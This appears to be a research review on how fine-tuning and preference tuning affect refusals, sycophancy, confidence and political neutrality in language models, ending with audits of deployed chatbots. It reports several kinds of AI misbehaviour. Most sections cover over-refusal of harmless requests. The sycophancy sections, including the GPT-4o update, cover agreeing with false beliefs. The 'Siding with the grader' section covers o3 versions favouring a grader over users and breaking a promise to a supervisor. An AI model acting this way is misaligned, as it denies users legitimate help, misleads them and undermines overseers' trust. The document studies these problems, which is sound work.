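A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. One of their harmful prompts is "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" A harmless prompt that resembles it is "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?"

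Suppose a training example answers the harmful prompt with a refusal that begins "Sorry". The model gives every possible first token a score, and the training step adjusts the parameters to raise the score of "Sorry" after that prompt. The researchers estimate the effect on the other prompt as follows:

1. They find the direction in which to change the parameters to raise one token's score after the harmful prompt.
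2. They move the parameters slightly in that direction and in the opposite one, and record how the scores after the jobs prompt change.
3. They repeat this for the highest-scoring first tokens and combine the changes into one number.
4. They divide that number by the result of pairing the jobs prompt with itself.

For example, if the harmful prompt gave a value of 6 and the jobs prompt paired with itself gave 10, the similarity would be 0.6. A high similarity means training on the harmful prompt strongly affects the model's response to the jobs prompt. The number has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the training raises or lowers refusal.

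The method comes from an approximation for the effect of one small training step:

Δ ln π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here x is the training prompt, x′ is the other prompt and y is the first token of the training answer. The learning rate η sets the step size. G describes how the training example changes the scores after x, K transfers that effect to x′, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. The similarity measure is the overall size of K.

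Lu, Xu and colleagues report similarity only as averages for groups of 25 prompts, not for the example pair. The average similarity between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, both from XSTest, was high throughout SFT. As expected from this similarity, the probabilities of refusing the two example prompts rose and fell together as the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B.

The training data paired 1,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF with refusals written by GPT-4o and added 20,000 ordinary examples. It did not include the raters' choices, so this was SFT, and the result again applies to preference tuning only by analogy. The formula partly supports the analogy, because a different training method changes G but not K, which depends only on the model and the two prompts. Preference tuning should therefore also affect similar prompts together, although the size and direction of the effect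 could differ.

To reduce these refusals, the researchers added a short stage before SFT that pushed the model's activations for 500 harmful prompts away from those for the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. After the same SFT as before, Qwen2.5 7B refused 29% of OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 66% without the extra stage. Llama 3 8B refused 15%, compared with 41%. Adding the XSTest prompts to the SFT data lowered Qwen's rate only to 47% and left Llama's at 41%.

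The extra stage also lowered the measured similarity between harmful and lookalike prompts. This is better evidence for the explanation than the fact that refusal probabilities for the two kinds of prompt moved together, although the stage may have changed the models in other ways. The stage also caused some loss of knowledge, with Llama 3's accuracy on one set of science questions falling from 45% to 39%.

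### Overlap inside the model

A model may refuse both a harmful prompt and a harmless lookalike even when its activations distinguish them. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat as it processed prompts through its 32 layers. At layer 13 the harmful and lookalike prompts formed distinguishable groups, but in later layers the groups increasingly overlapped. The overlap is suggestive at best, because a two-dimensional plot of thousands of numbers can hide a real separation. Meta had already trained the model with both SFT and RLHF, and the plots can't show which produced the overlap.

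The researchers then gave three existing chat models further SFT. For each example, they calculated the gradient, which describes how the parameters must change to make the training answer more probable. Harmful requests paired with refusals had similar gradients. Ten directions, which the researchers call the "refusal subspace", captured between 82% and 89% of the average gradient of these examples, measured by squared length. This subspace represents how the model learns to refuse, and is different from the refusal direction in the model's activations.

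To see whether this learning affects a harmless prompt x, they compared the probabilities of a refusal and a helpful answer:

m = ln P(refusal | x) − ln P(helpful answer | x)

If these were the only two answers, m would be the logarithm of the odds of refusing. After one small step on the harmful examples, m changes by approximately:

η · (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

Here g_refuse is the gradient for refusing x, g_help is the gradient for answering x helpfully, and g_harm is the average gradient for refusing the harmful examples. A refusal of x becomes relatively more likely if g_harm is more closely aligned with g_refuse than with g_help. Chen, Hao and colleagues tested a condition that guarantees this for a small enough step. It held for 70% to 84% of the 200 lookalike prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training. The share of prompts for which m rises could be higher, since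 m can also rise when the condition fails. But a rise in m doesn't mean that the model refuses.

The models had already been through preference tuning, but this evidence about how refusal spreads comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it applies to preference tuning only by analogy.

Refusal also has more than one direction in a model's activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to missing information or ability. Yet strengthening any of these directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts, which suggests that the different kinds share some mechanism. The study trained no models, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those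 of preference training.

Chen, Hao and colleagues' remedy limits learning along the refusal subspace when the model trains on lookalike prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. It also separates the model's internal representations of harmful and lookalike prompts. Llama 2 7B Chat originally refused 74% of their test questions from OR-Bench's hard subset. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 500 examples, including 100 lookalikes with helpful answers, lowered this to 34%, and the full method lowered it to 23%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary SFT. In Gemma 7B, ordinary SFT raised the refusal rate from 38% to 42%, while the full method lowered it to 30%.

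### Giving the reason without the refusal

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how far refusal spreads to harmless requests. A typical training refusal opens with a stock refusal statement and then explains the reason. Kim and Kim (2026) separated these two parts in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned four base models on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only the form of the answers to the harmful requests.

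After training on statements followed by reasons, Llama 3.1 8B declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, saying this could cause harm. After training on the reasons alone, it gave the steps. When asked how to blow up a house, the second model warned that doing so was illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions. This was in effect a refusal, but phrase matching would probably have missed it, so Kim and Kim used a language model as the judge.

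The table shows how often each version of Llama 3.1 8B properly answered harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, taken from XSTest and OKTest. The last column shows how often each version complied with harmful prompts from MaliciousInstruct.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% |
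| Refusal statement only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% |

Removing the refusal statement raised the XSTest answer rate by 32 percentage points. Replacing the statement with "Thank you for asking!" erased 27 points of that gain, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Much of the harm from a stock refusal therefore seems to come from using the same opening every time. This fits the hypothesis that a stock refusal is easier to learn than a good answer.

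Kim and Kim also tested whether training could make a single word trigger refusals. They chose "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained one version of the model for each word. They included refusal statements only in the answers to requests containing that word, about 51 of the 256 training requests. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. The model trained without any refusal statements answered 88% of the "shoot" questions. The version trained to refuse "shoot" requests answered 72%, while the other four answered 88% or 90%.

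Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing topic abstention, but it concerns words rather than subjects. The word "shoot", for example, can also refer to taking a photograph. The effect was also uneven. The number of "kill" questions answered fell by only three out of 50. The share of "money" questions answered fell in all five versions, from 60% to 42% or lower, so most of that drop did not depend on which word the statements accompanied.

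All of this training was supervised fine-tuning, so the results apply to preference tuning only by analogy. They do suggest that developers should vary the wording of the refusals they mark as preferred.

The same pattern appeared without any training when Kim and Kim put five example conversations, two of them about safety, in a base model's prompt. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the XSTest questions when the safety examples contained only reasons, compared with 52% when they also contained refusal statements.

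### Training on requests that look harmful

Another remedy is to train on many harmless requests that look dangerous. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the *FalseReject* dataset for this purpose. They had one language model write the requests and a second judge whether they were really unsafe. They kept a request only if at least one model in a separate group refused it and a further check found it harmless. The training answers distinguish between safe and unsafe readings of the request, help with the safe one and explain the concerns about the other.

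Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples from Tülu 3, with and without another 1,300 from *FalseReject*. Llama 3 8B gave a full or safe partial answer to 45% of OR-Bench's hard subset without the *FalseReject* examples and 65% with them. On test questions from *FalseReject* itself, the share rose from 57% to 99%. The smaller gain on OR-Bench suggests that part of what the model learned was specific to requests like those it had trained on.

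Training on *FalseReject* can also make a model more cautious. After SFT on general reasoning examples, the same base model gave safe responses to only 17% of AdvBench's harmful requests, while answering 98% of OR-Bench's hard subset. Adding a version of *FalseReject* with written reasoning raised both figures to 100%. The safety score counts safe partial answers as well as refusals, so the increase doesn't show that the model learned to refuse. These results also come from SFT, so they apply to preference tuning only by analogy.

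### What the remedies cost

The table compares each remedy with similar training that lacked it. All the lookalike results come from OR-Bench's hard subset except those of Kim and Kim, which come from XSTest.

| Study and remedy | Model | Lookalike requests refused, without → with | Harmful requests refused or handled safely, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, rewritten requests, SFT | Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 99.9% → 59.2% | 98.6% → 92.1% |
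| Xue and colleagues, rewritten requests, reinforcement learning | Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 98.5% → 57.1% | 91.8% → 74.7% |
| Lu, Xu and colleagues, separation before SFT | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% |
| Lu, Xu and colleagues, separation before SFT | Llama 3 8B | 41% → 15% | 93% → 91% |
| Chen, Hao and colleagues, adjusted gradients and separation | Llama 2 7B Chat | 34% → 23% | 97.9% → 98.6% |
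| Kim and Kim, reasons only | Llama 3.1 8B | 61% → 29% | 98% → 94% |
| Kim and Kim, reasons only | Mistral 7B | 51% → 25% | 100% → 94% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *FalseReject* | Llama 3 8B | 55% → 35% | 94.7% → 95.6% |

The studies use different harmful requests and judge answers in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Only Xue and colleagues count refusals of harmful requests directly, by phrase matching. The other figures are the share of answers that a language model judged safe or non-compliant, so the tested model could refuse less and still keep a high score.

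The rewritten requests reduced safety the most, especially with reinforcement learning, where the model failed to refuse 25% of the harmful requests, up from 8%. Training on reasons alone lowered safety on MaliciousInstruct by four to six points, which meant that Llama complied three times as often. But on four tests that included attempts to trick the model into complying, the model trained on reasons alone complied no more often on average than the version trained with refusal statements. Separating the prompts before SFT lowered safety by only one or two points. The adjusted gradients and *FalseReject* did not measurably reduce safety on these tests, but they also removed fewer refusals of lookalike requests.

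A remedy that works with SFT may not work with every form of preference tuning. Adding comparisons that rank a refusal of a harmless prompt below another response helped in OpenAI's RLHF training but made little difference in Zbib and colleagues' DPO training.

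## Hedging, neutrality and agreement with the user

Preference tuning also changes answers that do engage with a subject. Instead of refusing, a model can hedge, present both sides without taking one, or agree with what the user seems to believe. If raters like such answers, tuning could change how a model discusses sensitive subjects without making it avoid them.

### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call it "sycophancy" when a model seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a false belief. Perez and colleagues demonstrated this early on in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They used multiple-choice questions in which a user first states a view, for instance on politics, and found that models trained by RLHF to be helpful tended to give answers that matched the view. They suspected that flaws in human preferences were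 responsible.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, using more realistic tasks. The assistants praised an argument more when users claimed to like it and less when they claimed to dislike it. When users questioned correct answers with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when users suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure of it.

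All five assistants were trained on human feedback, so these tests could not isolate its effect. The researchers therefore examined the feedback itself. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF for 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

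Sharma and colleagues then studied the reward model for Claude 2, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They first used it for rejection sampling, choosing among up to 32 answers from an older, helpful-only model. This made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and give biased feedback. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pre-training and SFT probably contributed to it, but the reward model did not penalise it enough to remove it.

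In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the corrections contained no explanation and the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but the endorsement still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

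Human raters also usually preferred corrections that came with an explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, which suggests that they chose wrongly because a false argument convinced them, not because it confirmed their own views. Training on these mistakes could still make a model more sycophantic.

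Imitating preferred answers can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues asked the models they had trained on HH-RLHF whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about demographic groups. Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%, so the models became more willing to endorse claims on a sensitive subject rather than avoid it. Most of the increase came from SFT on the preferred answers, before PPO or DPO. The researchers suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users.

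### When agreement is appropriate

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined human preference data at Meta. Because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, a language model judged whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer supported it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

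| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Arena voters rewarded agreement most where it was least appropriate, while participants in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that resisted an invalid moral claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that people generally teach models to flatter them. They also point out that a model could learn to agree broadly from a dataset in which most agreement was justified.

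A weak preference can have a large effect. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If that preference applied equally to every prompt and β were 0.1, the idealised formula would multiply the odds of giving the more agreeable answer by about 35. This figure is only a rough guide because the table shows that the preference is far from uniform.

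The researchers tested the effect of training only with AI judges. They selected 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with grading instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the values than when they played them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

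Agreement can also increase without any training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. An auditor who finds that a chatbot flatters users therefore has to check what the developer put in the prompt before blaming preference tuning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming too agreeable began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and started restoring the previous version the next day.

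OpenAI had trained the update with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. A new signal came from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

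This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and neither statement reports a test of the same model without the user ratings. Users give thumbs-up ratings to single answers rather than comparing answers, though both kinds of feedback train a model towards what people approve of.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. User approval was a poor check in this case because the training had just increased its influence on the model.

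When users expressed displeasure, Anthropic's 2022 assistant recommended a therapist, whereas the GPT-4o update encouraged their feelings. Anthropic's raters had been looking for harm, while ChatGPT users were judging whether they liked an answer. This difference could explain why human feedback pushed one model too far away from emotional subjects and the other too far into them, although the models also differed in many other ways.

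### Confidence and admitting ignorance

Raters' tastes can affect how much doubt a model expresses. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after preference tuning, one tuned with PPO and the other with DPO. Each version answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Both models gave mostly high ratings after tuning, whereas their earlier ratings were more spread out.

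To find out why, the researchers attached a high confidence rating to one copy of each answer and a low rating to another. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. Since the copies differed only in their confidence ratings, this is good evidence that the reward models give higher scores for stated confidence itself.

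It is less clear whether tuning makes the ratings less accurate. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Leng and colleagues say ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but for Llama 3 8B the error fell in nine of 12 comparisons. On a set of maths problems solved step by step, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. The model seems to have been almost fully confident both before and after tuning, so its calibration improved mainly because it was right more often.

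Leng and colleagues reduced the bias without abandoning RLHF. One method further trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other adjusted the reward during PPO, so that high confidence raised the reward for answers that scored above the recent average and lowered it for those below. When Llama 3 8B answered common-sense questions directly, its calibration error was 0.17 with ordinary PPO, 0.12 with the first method and 0.05 with the second, with little change in accuracy.

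This experiment measured confidence ratings and did not count answers of "I don't know". A model can answer every question while giving some answers a low confidence rating. But HH-RLHF raters disliked uncertainty, which suggests that ordinary preferences also discourage models from admitting ignorance. Deliberately rewarding abstention can make models admit ignorance more often, as in Suresh and colleagues' image experiment.

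The same tuning could therefore make a model less likely to admit ignorance and more likely to decline a sensitive request. A single refusal rate would hide the change, because a drop in questions declined for lack of knowledge or ability could cancel out a rise in safety refusals.

### Political views before and after tuning

Studies of language models' politics usually measure which side a model takes. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measures this in Olmo 3 7B as a base model, after SFT, after DPO and in its final form. The test used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare. Each statement appeared in 72 variations of wording and instruction, and the model answered each variation 30 times.

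The model leaned the same way at every stage, generally towards left-wing policies such as a larger welfare state and more environmental protection. The base model's positions were weaker, and in two of eight policy areas it had no statistically significant position, partly because base models follow instructions poorly. These results suggest that preference tuning did not create this model's political leaning.

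The training text leaned the same way. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training data, 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data. But most documents were neutral, and the correlation does not prove that the data caused the behaviour. The DPO data would also push a model to the left only if the chosen answers leaned further left than the rejected ones, which the overall ratio does not measure.

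Other base models seem closer to the centre. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that several had almost no overall political bias, while their instruction-tuned versions were further to the left. The estimates for the base models were very uncertain because those models answered poorly. Instruction tuning can include both SFT and preference tuning, so the comparison cannot show which caused the shift.

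Reward models could contribute to such a shift. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested several open reward models on pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. On average, the models scored the left-leaning statements higher. The gap was larger in larger models, but these also had different training data. Training a chatbot with such a reward model might move its stated opinions to the left, though the scores alone do not show that it would start to volunteer opinions.

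Whether preference training makes a model more or less neutral depends on which answers the comparisons favour. In *PoliTune* (2024), DPO on right-leaning preferences moved Llama 3 8B to the right on the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) used DPO to remove neutrality from Gemma 3 27B so that it could play political parties negotiating a coalition. Combative partisan answers were marked as chosen, and neutral or opposing answers as rejected. According to the paper, this stage was added because a model trained only by SFT goes back to an encyclopaedic tone when challenged. A developer could presumably reverse the labels to make a model more neutral.

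A comparison of two Olmo models also suggests that the content of the preferences matters more than the method. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) measured how strongly the models favoured harmless options over harmful ones. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this bias stayed flat through SFT and rose sharply at DPO. In Olmo 3 32B Think, a reasoning version, it stayed near the base model's level throughout. Both models went through DPO, but the Instruct model learned from comparisons of chat answers, while the Think model learned from comparisons of reasoning on set problems. Their other training also differed, so the comparison is not controlled.

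### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Which side a model favours does not show whether it treats users on both sides fairly. Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of such fairness in late 2025, when the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Both tests count refusals separately from other forms of bias, which helps distinguish avoiding a political subject from discussing it neutrally.

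Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair requests the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
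|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Most of these models treated the two sides similarly, and those with published refusal rates rarely refused. A model could be even-handed without much hedging by writing a one-sided essay for each side on request. Llama 4 was the least even-handed of the six and had the highest refusal rate of any model in the test.

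A high score for neutrality could partly reflect a model that avoids the question, because the grader can mistake avoidance for neutrality. When Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, the results for Llama 4 differed the most. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes marked a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

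The test also can't show what preference tuning contributed. Anthropic ran the Claude models, Grok and Llama with system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini without them. The Claude prompt told the model to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that system prompts could noticeably affect the results.

Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits. This explains Claude's reticence about its own opinions more directly than raters' votes do. The traits include a willingness to discuss political issues in a balanced way, and giving information and different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. PRISM raters disliked answers that withheld an opinion, so training on their choices alone would probably not have produced this style.

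OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a smaller test that covers more kinds of bias. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with questions on each topic written from five political positions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a personal opinion, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason.

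Refusals and dismissals were rare. When the models showed bias, they more often gave opinions of their own, left out a side or amplified the user's language. Amplifying the user's language is a political form of sycophancy. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this improvement to one stage of training.

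In these tests, the remaining political bias was mostly in the content of the models' answers and seldom took the form of a refusal. The tests used only questions the developers chose, mainly about the United States, and independent audits have found that some deployed models decline political questions much more often.

### Siding with the grader

A model that learns to please raters might also learn to act on what it believes its grader wants, even when users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run.

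The researchers fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the quotation marks in the model's code changed to match the grader's supposed preference, the model was favouring the grader over the users. The researchers planted these beliefs through training because a model might recognise the test if the prompt stated the preferences.

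Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another, with no grader involved, the results changed much less between versions. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When those preferences were reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early version did so 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second.

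This training was very different from human preference tuning. It aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. The invented documents described an automatic code grader, not people choosing between conversations. The evidence also comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes a grader rewards, but it does not show that RLHF has this effect.

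If RLHF taught a chatbot to act on its beliefs about what its grader wants, the chatbot might decline a subject when it believed the grader wanted caution, and flatter the user when it believed the grader wanted approval. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what its grader rewards when it is in conversation, but they did not test that setting.

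## Which subjects deployed models decline

Independent researchers can rarely retrain a commercial chatbot or inspect its training data, so they audit it by sending it prompts and counting the ones it declines. These audits are the best evidence of what users encounter. They have found very large differences between developers in how often models refuse harmless requests and which subjects they avoid. But an audit alone can seldom show whether preference tuning caused a refusal.

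### Over-refusal in open models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports results for 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and two sets about demographic groups, and language models judged the answers. The table shows some of the OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
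|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B (India) | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.1% | 15.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |

The refusal rates appear to come from OR-Bench's full set, so they are not comparable with the much higher rates that other studies found on its hard subset.

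Across all the models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of unsafe answers. Airavata refused the most harmless prompts but still answered more than a tenth of the toxic ones unsafely, while Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures.

Al Hasan and Biswas argue that refusal behavior is stable within a model family, and that post-training therefore matters more than architecture or size. The first claim is doubtful for Llama. On OR-Bench, over-refusal fell from 11.1% in Llama 3 8B to 3.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3% in the larger Llama 3.3. Stability within a family also would not show which stage of training was responsible, because models in the same family tend to share pre-training data too.

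The XSTest results probably understate over-refusal. All the published rates are multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the researchers divided the number of refusals on the 250 safe prompts by the total of 450 prompts. If so, the rate for Llama 2 7B was about 18% rather than the reported 10%.

The prompts about demographic groups provide some evidence of topic abstention. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in one set, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. These results fit the idea that a model can learn to associate a group's name with refusal if the name appears mostly in hateful requests. But the audit did not examine the training data, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

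### Over-refusal in protein design

None of those models is newer than early 2025. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026, including leading commercial ones, on 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests form 47 groups of three. Each group repeats the same task with three proteins, one from a human (benign), one from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and one from a toxin or one of the most strictly controlled organisms (dual-use). Each model answered every request five times, and three other models judged most of the answers.

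The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any well-trained model should refuse, because they are meant to cause harm and have no defensive or medical purpose. The table gives the refusal rates of eight models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
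| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 comes closest to topic abstention, since it refused nearly all of these requests regardless of risk. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 also made almost no distinction between high and low risk, but they answered nearly everything.

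Weidener and colleagues score how well a model distinguishes between requests as its refusal rate on dual-use requests minus its refusal rate on benign ones. Grok 4.20 scored best, at 79 percentage points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 13. But the dual-use requests describe legitimate research, so a developer could reasonably want its model to answer them. When the score uses the clearly harmful requests instead, Gemini gets 92 points and Grok gets 97. How well a model seems to judge risk therefore depends on which requests its developer meant it to refuse.

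Refusals also depended on the type of task, not just on whether the request involved biology. Anthropic's four models refused 10% of benign requests about predicting a protein's structure, but 84% of those about designing an enzyme.

Anthropic's refusals probably came largely from a filter. When its models refused the clearly harmful requests, the service returned a content-filter notice. In the main test, the judges found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which suggests that the refusals were a few stock messages. Weidener and colleagues also tried four other system prompts on a smaller set of requests. Overall refusal rates changed by less than 7 points for two Anthropic models, but by between 27 and 87 points for three other companies' models. They conclude that they measured Anthropic's whole service and not the model alone.

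The similarity between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also suggests a shared filter. The two models differed on only six of 703 matched answers, even though the test sampled answers with some randomness. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more of the requests, 21 of them benign. The researchers compare this increase with the excessive caution that RLHF can produce, but a stricter filter would explain it at least as well.

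### What Tülu 3 learned to decline

Most audits start with a fixed list of prompts, so they can miss subjects that nobody thought to test. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for these subjects. The program gets a model to name subjects it may avoid and uses each one to find others. It then tests each subject with ordinary requests and counts it as declined if the model refuses at least half of them.

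To find out how much the search misses, the researchers ran it on Tülu 3 8B, a model whose declined subjects they already knew because its developers had published its safety training data. The data cover 36 topics. The search found 30 of them according to the paper's detailed results, or 31 according to its summary. Asking the model what it would not discuss found 28.

Many of these topics are types of request rather than subjects in the usual sense, including incomplete requests, tasks the model cannot perform and questions that treat it as a person, such as asking it to share a dream. Refusing some of these would be capability abstention. Other topics, including fraud, privacy violations and misinformation, are closer to what people mean when they complain that a chatbot avoids a subject.

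Tülu 3's training data are public, so researchers can compare the subjects it declines with those it was trained to decline. If a subject it declines appears in the data, the refusal was probably taught deliberately, while other refusals may be side effects of training. With closed models, outsiders can only guess which refusals were deliberate.

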